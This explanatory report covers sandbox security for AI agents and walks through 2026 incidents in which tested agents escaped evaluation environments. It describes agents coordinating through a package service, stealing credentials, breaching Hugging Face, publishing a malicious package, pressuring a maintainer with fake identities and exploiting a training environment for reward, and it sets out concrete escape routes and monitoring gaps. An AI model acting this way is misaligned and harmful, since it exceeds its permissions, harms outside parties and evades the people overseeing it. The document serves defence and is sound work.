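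*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things to limit: which tools the agent can see, when it can use them (only if the current step needs them), what it can pass to them, how much data they return and what it can delegate to other agents. For the example job, the lab could offer a model-calling tool that accepts only one model's name and caps the number of calls. If the agent starts a helper to test its code, the helper may not need access to the model.

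### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Programs commonly keep API keys in environment variables or files, and an agent with a shell can read both. An attacker can then steal a key by planting instructions in a package or web page, if the agent follows them. A **credential broker** is a service that holds the keys outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a real key. The broker identifies the run, checks whether the run's policy permits the request, adds the key and forwards the request.

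Docker's sandboxes give the agent a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the host adds the real key to requests for approved services. NVIDIA's OpenShell handles model calls similarly, and its router first removes any credentials that the sandbox supplies. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the agent uploaded files with a key that the attacker had provided. A router that discarded that key would probably have kept the files out of the attacker's account.

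A lab could instead leave a key in the sandbox and restrict what the key can do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls this an obvious mitigation but notes that it assumes the model can't do much harm with a restricted token, an assumption that becomes less safe as models improve. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so anyone who obtained them could have started new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic therefore put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach rather than rely on restricting them. For custom tools, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credentials from a vault and calls the outside service.

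A broker prevents the agent from copying a key, but the agent can still misuse the key through the broker. If the broker forwards every request, the agent can delete files or spend money as easily as if it held the key. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many keys and processes requests from untrusted agents. TRM Labs' *Never give an AI agent a credential*, the company's account of adding a feature to a broker, warns that a bug in a broker can leak a key, insert the wrong secret or let requests through when a check fails.

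Standards for brokers are still at an early stage. *CB4A* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would give agents only short-lived proxy credentials with narrow permissions.

### One credential per run

Each run needs its own credential so that a broker can tell runs apart and apply different rules to them. If 1,000 evaluation runs share one login for the package service, the service can't give them different permissions, so it can't stop one run from reading a file that another left there. The service also logs every run under the same name, so an investigator who finds a malicious upload can't tell from the log which agent made it.

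Sharing a login also makes it harder to respond to misuse, because revoking it stops all 1,000 runs and staff may hesitate to do that. If each run has its own credential, staff can revoke one without affecting the others. OpenAI removed a shared package-service credential from new research workloads in July 2026, after agents exploited it.

*Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each agent its own certificate when the agent starts. Its gateway passes the agent's identity on to every service behind it. Otherwise, those services would receive only the gateway's identity, and actions could be traced only as far as the gateway. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that sharing secrets among several agents makes least privilege and traceability difficult to maintain.

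### Permissions that undo other boundaries

The network rules, pod settings and roles described above are all records in the control plane, so any account with permission to edit them can undo them. Some of the permissions that allow this look minor, as the examples from Kubernetes' guidance in the table show.

| Permission | What it can undo |
| --- | --- |
| Create pods in a namespace | Separation within the namespace, because a new pod can use its stored secrets and any of its service accounts |
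| Create privileged pods | The boundary between a container and its host |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Network and pod security rules that depend on those labels |
| Create tokens for service accounts | The separate identities of workloads |
| Use `escalate`, `bind` or `impersonate` | Role-based access control, because the holder can gain rights that nobody granted |
| Use `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Separation between pods on a node, because the holder can run commands in all of them |

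Permission to change labels can indirectly give an agent more access. For example, a database's NetworkPolicy might accept connections from any namespace with the label `trusted`. An agent that can add this label to its own namespace can then reach the database without anyone changing the policy. The last permission in the table allows its holder to send commands, even though `get` usually means read-only access. These commands also bypass the cluster's audit log.

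Some evaluation systems need a few of these permissions. For example, a framework that starts sandboxes on Kubernetes has to create pods. The lab can give that permission to the trusted runner outside the sandbox, restrict the runner to one namespace and have the cluster reject privileged pods there. Changes to roles and egress rules are good candidates for two-person approval, because one careless edit can affect every workload in the cluster.

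The same applies to cloud roles. If a job's role can edit its own policy, an intruder can add any permission that the two-rule policy above leaves out.

### Does strict access slow research?

Many researchers would say that least privilege slows their work, and they have a reasonable case. Research is exploratory, so nobody can list in advance every dataset or log a project will need. A researcher who discovers at midnight that she lacks a permission may leave expensive GPUs idle until morning. Strict rules can even weaken security if people respond by sharing accounts or requesting broad roles to avoid asking again.

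With emergency access, a researcher who needs a permission at midnight gets it immediately. The system alerts the security team, and someone reviews the reason the next day. This works well for restarting a job or reading an error log, but it is a poor way to grant access to raw weights, because a later review can't undo the copying of a model.

Automated approval reduces the number of requests that wait for a person. A rule might immediately grant project members eight hours' access to any non-sensitive dataset. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists similar measures for agents, including automatic elevation under a policy and limits that someone approves in advance.

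A calculation with invented figures shows how much time automatic approval could save. If 200 researchers each make three access requests a week, wait two hours for each and lose half of that time, the lab loses 200 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 600 hours a week, the work of 15 full-time employees. If rules approve 90 percent of the requests immediately, the loss falls to 60 hours a week.

A lab can offer interfaces that let people work on a model without copying its weights. A researcher could send prompts, read activations (the numbers a model computes internally) or submit a training job that runs where the weights are held and returns only the results. This is enough for much research on how models behave, but less suitable for engineers who need to run their own low-level code on the machines that hold the weights. The lab also needs to limit the interface's output, since activations can be large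 and a very flexible query tool might let someone reconstruct the weights piece by piece.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much limiting access slows research at an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from simulated office work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, and weighted each permission by its risk. Compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions, department-level roles reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9 percent. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed increased the reduction to 84.4 percent.

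The extra protection had a substantial drawback, because the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of the test tasks. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in only 11 percent but more often granted permissions that a task didn't need. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which required that fewer than 10 percent of tasks lose a needed permission and that precision be at least 0.90. The 84.4 percent also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. An attacker who can alter the task description can also cause the model to grant excessive permissions.

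Noyan also tested rules that forbid certain combinations of permissions, a form of separation of duties for software. When these rules had to work without the model, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of the departments' legitimate tasks.

These results come from one independent researcher and synthetic data, so they give little indication of what a real lab would lose. They are also difficult to compare with results from other systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, user burden and delays as well as attacks prevented.

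A redesign for security can also remove delays. When Anthropic separated its agents from their sandboxes and put credentials out of reach, the median wait for a first response fell by about 60 percent. The wait fell because containers started only when an agent needed them, so the figure doesn't measure the credential proxy's effect on speed.

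## Why did evaluation environments fail in 2026?

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. The tests measured hacking skill, and all three organizations had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by breaking through a service they were allowed to use. In Anthropic's tests, an outside company's environment had an internet connection that nobody knew about. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

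### OpenAI: out through the package service

The agents at OpenAI had no direct internet access. They got Python packages and other software from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many research workloads logged into it with the same credential, which let agents upload files as well as download them.

According to OpenAI, the trouble began in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential already allowed this, so it took no hacking. By May 26, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

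ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On June 26, agents working on it used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator rights. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for machines that accept connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were also using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run didn't have to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded the service late on July 4.

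While investigating the outage on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuilt version no longer gave new workloads the shared credential, and it blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. But the managers leading the incident response did not yet realize how much the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again. The repair had fixed the known flaws in the service, but agents could still connect to it, and it could still connect to the internet.

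The events of July 9 show most clearly which layers worked. Two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt. The agent instead got out through the package service by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The outbound rule worked as intended, but it was almost irrelevant because the agent could reach the internet through another system it had access to.

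Once outside, the agents looked for solutions to their test tasks and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

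OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19, 22 days after the June alert, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud-hosted secrets manager and used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine that hosted the package service. Some also regained administrator rights with key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service. On July 20, OpenAI found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones that Hugging Face knew had been stolen.

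### Anthropic: a connection that nobody knew about

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs, all in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests.

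Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, so the agents didn't have to break out of the environment to get online.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get further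 into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Some safeguards worked. The tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and PyPI's security system removed the package automatically. But neither company had checked all the internet paths before the tests began, and nobody was watching the logs as the agents worked.

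A lab can catch this mistake by attempting a forbidden connection before each run, as suggested earlier for network policies. It has to try this from every machine the agent might gain control of, including the practice targets in a hacking test, since the agent is supposed to break into them.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported it in September. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

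The same partner built all four evaluations, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The newsletter Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that, according to OpenAI, Irregular made the same mistake with some of OpenAI's models, which then hacked a real target. If several labs buy tests from one supplier, one misunderstanding about network access can expose all of them. This is the shared-cause problem from the arithmetic of layers.

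### AISI: access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

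One agent also left public messages on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI had given the agents separate virtual machines, but they could still exchange information through a public website, much as OpenAI's agents did through the package service.

AISI discovered the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

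The incident rates from AISI and Anthropic aren't directly comparable because they are based on different kinds of runs. Agents misbehaved in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, all of which were part of one exercise with open internet access. Anthropic's July review found incidents in about one run in 23,500, but Anthropic's total covers many different evaluations and includes any run that might have had an internet connection.

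| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route to the internet | Flaws in a shared package service | A connection left open by mistake | Access granted on purpose |
| What failed | The package service and the sandbox's inner boundary | The isolation that the prompt promised | The judgment that open access was an acceptable risk |
| What held | Outbound controls, against a direct connection | Separation from Anthropic's internal systems | The virtual machines, and the maintainer's review |
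| What was missing | A block on indirect routes, and a decision to stop the run in June | A connection test before each run, and live monitoring | Limits on destinations, and live monitoring |

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

On July 20, OpenAI required all workloads in its research container service to run in small virtual machines and temporarily cut off their outbound access. It later removed the package service from that environment.

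OpenAI's August plan makes virtual-machine sandboxes a lasting requirement for high-risk or untrusted model code. It also adds two layers of network isolation around that code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, but they can get cached copies of web content from a service when a specific task requires it. Additional controls are meant to prevent a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary.

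The virtual machines may be the less important half of OpenAI's plan. Agents had already gained root inside a virtual machine on July 9, and the network controls blocked the direct connection. The second network layer would have prevented the escape only if it had also limited what the package service could contact. The plan covers this by requiring that any service agents can still reach be isolated, restricted or replaced. The second layer will also add less protection if the two layers share a weakness, such as a single administrator account.

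OpenAI had another failure less than a month after it published the plan. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past DNS filtering and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. DNS filtering controls which names a machine can look up, but blocking connections to addresses the machine already has takes a firewall or a proxy. The August plan listed several network changes as still in progress, so the failure is weak evidence against the finished design. But it shows that agents were still running behind inadequate controls two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

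AISI's main change is that its staff must now justify granting internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. AISI is also building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, the simulated networks that agents attack. Cyber tests had been the only AISI evaluations without such controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

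On October 1, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the principle behind the changes: an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Other labs have since disclosed undesired behavior by agents. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among them. These cases may not all involve a failed test environment.

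### Faulty environments or misaligned models?

One explanation for the incidents is that the environments were faulty and the agents merely did what hacking tests require. Another is that the models were misaligned, meaning they didn't reliably act as their developers intended or stay within the limits of their task.

Anthropic initially blamed the environment more than the model, judging in July that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). Claude had been told that it had no internet access and that its job was to break into a system, so it could reasonably assume that anything it found was part of the exercise.

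Six weeks later, in its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. After further experiments, it identified two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

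In the most informative experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the PyPI incident with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely than the model in the incident to see these results as signs of a real system. This suggests that the model could recognize the evidence but misread it while pursuing the task.

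Anthropic had reported in July that its newest model stopped an attack once it recognized a real target. In the experiments, the company also reran that incident from earlier points, and the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original outcome may have been luck. More encouragingly, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

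AISI's investigation of its own incident also points to the model as a cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original evaluation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express, the researchers also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the model, but the two teams studied different incidents and altered the evidence in different ways.

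Differences between models are further evidence that the environment can't be the whole explanation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because every replay started from a history Mythos 5 had produced. The other models might never have reached that point, or might have reacted to the unfamiliar history. But if the environment alone had determined the outcome, the rates would have been much closer.

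There is also good evidence that the environments influenced the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

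A model's system prompt and harness also affect its behavior. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using the system prompt and harness from its commercial products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary. If the same model can behave so differently, "misaligned" describes how it acts in certain conditions better than it describes a fixed trait.

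At OpenAI, faulty training environments also contributed to the misaligned behavior. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. A model rewarded this way learns that exploring and exploiting its surroundings is a good way to finish a task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic looked for a similar cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but could not identify a single one.

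When a connection is left open by accident, both explanations can be part of one calculation:

P(harm) = P(connection is open) × P(agent misuses it, if open)

In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If 1 percent of test environments had an accidental connection (an invented figure), replacing Mythos 5 with one of the newer models would reduce the chance of harm per run from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. Keeping Mythos 5 but finding nine out of ten of those connections would reduce it to 0.08 percent. In this example, checking the network reduces the risk more than replacing the model, and it is much easier than retraining one.

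The formula fits OpenAI's case less well, because the agents opened the connection themselves. Both probabilities rise as models become more persistent and capable, so a lab can't assume that an environment that contained last year's model will contain the next one. AISI admits that, after judging open access acceptable for earlier models, it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

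### What a closed test fails to measure

The argument for open internet access is that a closed test may make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents access because a skilled human attacker would have it. Such attackers look up documentation, download tools and read about recent flaws. An agent without these resources might fail a task that it could complete for a criminal who provides them. The lab might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, and people outside the lab would suffer the harm. If the test is closed, some of the risk to third parties may therefore return later in a different form.

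Open access can also inflate scores. OpenAI's agents went online to find the answers to ExploitGym, which was supposed to measure whether they could find and exploit flaws themselves. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score from an open test may partly reflect an agent's skill at finding published solutions, which is useful to know about but different from the skill being tested.

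An open test puts outsiders at immediate risk without their consent. Neither the maintainer who received the malicious code nor the companies whose data Claude reached had agreed to take part in an experiment. An agent running on the open internet with its safeguards off may also be more dangerous than any version that customers can use.

Much of the internet's value to an agent under test comes from reading, which doesn't require a live connection. A lab can instead provide stored web pages, a package mirror that has no internet access itself, and a fixed set of security tools. The example job needs only its packages and its model. For other tasks, a lab could run harmless exercises with and without live access to estimate what it would lose by working offline. If the scores are nearly the same, there is little reason to give the hacking tests live access.

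Simulations can partly test how an agent would treat a person who answers back or a service that reacts to an attack, which stored pages can't do. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks tamper with software other people rely on, like the one on the GitHub project in July. This time, AISI could measure the behavior without involving a real maintainer.

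Simulation results are hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it thinks that nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real. If evaluators accept that advice, they can learn a good deal from closed tests and have less reason to risk open ones.

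Some evaluations may still need a live connection, for example to test whether an agent can attack a working commercial service. The lab could then allow connections only to systems whose owners have agreed to the test, and list those systems in the prompt. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments with Mythos 5 make that less certain, so the network should also enforce the list.

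## How are the layers tested, watched and shut off?

A lab can build every layer described so far and still lose control of an agent if someone changes a setting after the last inspection or nobody acts on an alarm. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published new procedures for testing and watching their environments. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA followed on October 16 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's new name for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs agencies to use the term in official communications.

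### The federal practices

The document is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It centers on the **control incident**, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so AISI's agents probably caused a control incident when they attacked a real project, even though they were allowed to use the internet. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The file theft through Claude Cowork wouldn't count, because the agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions.

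A **near-miss** is an event that carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one. An example might be an open internet connection that a check finds minutes before an agent starts.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause only a control incident.

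The table below condenses the ten practices, using the agencies' list and a summary in the National Law Review, a legal publication.

| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limits on access, networks and communication, and a way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors and risk assessments |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watching the model, harness, host and network, and planting decoys |
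| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keeping agents away from logs, and attacking the monitors in tests |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Saving weights, environments and time-stamped logs, including refused actions |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stopping affected runs, pausing similar agents and revoking credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilding from trusted copies and testing every control before a restart |
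| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Meeting legal duties, then sharing incidents and near-misses voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publishing details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The first practice consists of ten technical controls, several of which match recommendations in earlier sections. Labs should give agents only the access their tasks require, restrict the network with a strict allowlist where possible, and route any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also follow good engineering practice, because agents exploit poor security.

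Other controls respond to how agents behaved in 2026. Where possible, labs should use infrastructure once and then discard it, and agents should communicate with each other only through intended channels. The example job already does both through its fresh virtual machines and download-only package mirror. Labs should also identify and restrict the ways an agent could keep a foothold in a system or communicate without permission. The agencies single out the dangers of copying model weights and running a model where nobody monitors it. The agent's instructions should state the scope of its task and any restrictions.

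The remaining controls are designed on the assumption that something will go wrong. A lab should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, build software that enforces those decisions automatically, and have a way to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. It should test its controls with human and AI attackers before relying on them, but use AI attackers only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. It should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently. This expectation probably changes daily work the most. A lab that runs thousands of agents next to a minor flaw can't safely leave it until next month's maintenance, the way a company that expects occasional attacks might.

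### Checks before the job starts

Under the federal practices, the example job needs a structured risk assessment and can start only if the lab's leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover many runs, so the lab doesn't have to repeat the approval 1,000 times.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the technical checks that should follow. Anthropic admits that its outside evaluations had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It has asked every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices it also follows internally.

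Under Anthropic's practices, which cover only cyber evaluations, the sandbox should by default have no internet access except to the model's API. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox, and evaluators should verify these restrictions before every evaluation. The example job's package connection goes beyond that default. The practices don't apply to this job, but the lab could still follow them by installing the packages in the machine's image beforehand.

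If the lab keeps the package connection, a script in each new virtual machine can test the boundary. The script tries to reach a public website, the cloud metadata address, the control plane and a neighboring run, and to upload a file to the package mirror. All five attempts should fail. It then downloads a package and sends one prompt to the model, and both should succeed. A connection can also fail because the destination is offline, so the lab should first confirm from another machine that each forbidden destination is working.

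Next, the lab confirms that the agent can complete the task. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a challenge is impossible. A sandbox can also make a solvable task impossible. In May, OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, and the agent tried to break into the package service to get them. For the example job, an engineer could write a faster version of the slow code and run it in the same sandbox with the same scoring program. If that solution fails, the lab should repair the test before giving it to an agent.

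Under Anthropic's practices, the model then looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and, after that, tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely. The sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox.

Anthropic recommends testing at length because evaluators may run an evaluation thousands of times. If an agent fails to escape in n independent attempts, a standard statistical rule lets the lab be 95 percent confident that the chance of escape per attempt is below about 3/n. After 300 failures, that limit is 1 percent, which would still allow about ten escapes in 1,000 runs. Lowering it to one escape in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 attempts without an escape. Real attempts aren't independent, so the rule is only a rough guide to how much testing is enough.

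The prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies but the claim is false, as it was in Anthropic's own incidents.

### Configuration drift

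**Configuration drift** occurs when a running system gradually departs from the configuration its owner approved, usually through small, reasonable changes. For example, an engineer might open a connection to fix an urgent problem and forget to close it, or an update might reset an option to its default.

The example job's boundary can change even if nobody touches the job's own settings. If an engineer temporarily gives the package mirror internet access, the sandbox regains the indirect path the lab had closed, but comparing the sandbox's settings with the approved version would show no difference. The lab therefore needs to test what the sandbox can reach as well as compare files. Starting each run on a fresh machine removes changes made inside the old one, but it doesn't undo changes to a firewall or a shared service.

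Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Problems had also built up in its training environments. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent for faults such as misconfiguration, and required each repaired environment to pass certification again.

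FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* argues that a completed assessment can't show whether today's defenses and response procedures will work together. Under its August plan, OpenAI is trying to make testing continuous. It is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test research environments, including their shared services and infrastructure settings, and is adding automated probers that repeatedly check whether controls still work. A lab should do such checks before each run, after any change to a shared service, and throughout jobs that last for days.

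### Records and live monitoring

While the job runs, the lab collects four kinds of records:

| Record | What it can show about the example job |
| --- | --- |
| Host | Unexpected programs, or attempts to gain higher privileges |
| Network | Which connections the job attempted, and how much data it sent |
| Identity | Which credential made each request, and what it requested |
| Control plane | Who created the virtual machine or changed its rules |

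OpenAI's plan sets a common baseline for monitoring identity, network and control-plane activity across research environments, and adds sensors on the hosts.

The workload must not be able to alter these records. An agent with root in its virtual machine can rewrite any log stored there, so the host, gateway and identity service should keep their own logs. They can send copies to storage that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. The lab also has to protect the monitoring system's credentials. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on July 19 included credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool.

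A gap in the records should also stop the job. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity by agents.

The practices also recommend **canaries**, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its boundary. The lab could put a fake key to the weight store on the host, outside the example job's virtual machine. No legitimate program uses the key, so any attempt to use it strongly suggests that something has escaped the virtual machine. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

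Records help investigators after a run, but some monitors can intervene during it. Anthropic built a classifier to detect aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its outside evaluators to use a monitor that is configured with the scope of the exercise and ends any run that violates it.

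AISI, by contrast, hadn't built its monitoring to watch evaluations as they ran, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It has since added real-time monitoring, tightened internet access and reassessed its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that these changes let AISI resume most of its evaluation work around October 1.

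A monitor can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, so a lab should use chain-of-thought monitoring to supplement the four kinds of records.

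Monitors need testing as much as sandboxes do. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) describes two organizations that asked CISA to attack them. At one, CISA's team took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, and the security staff never flagged it. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first intrusion. A lab can run the same kind of exercise by staging harmless violations and counting how many trigger an alert.

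### Missed events and false alarms

A monitor that flags more activity misses fewer harmful runs but raises more false alarms. How many of its alerts are real also depends on how often agents misbehave:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of runs that are harmful, d is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags.

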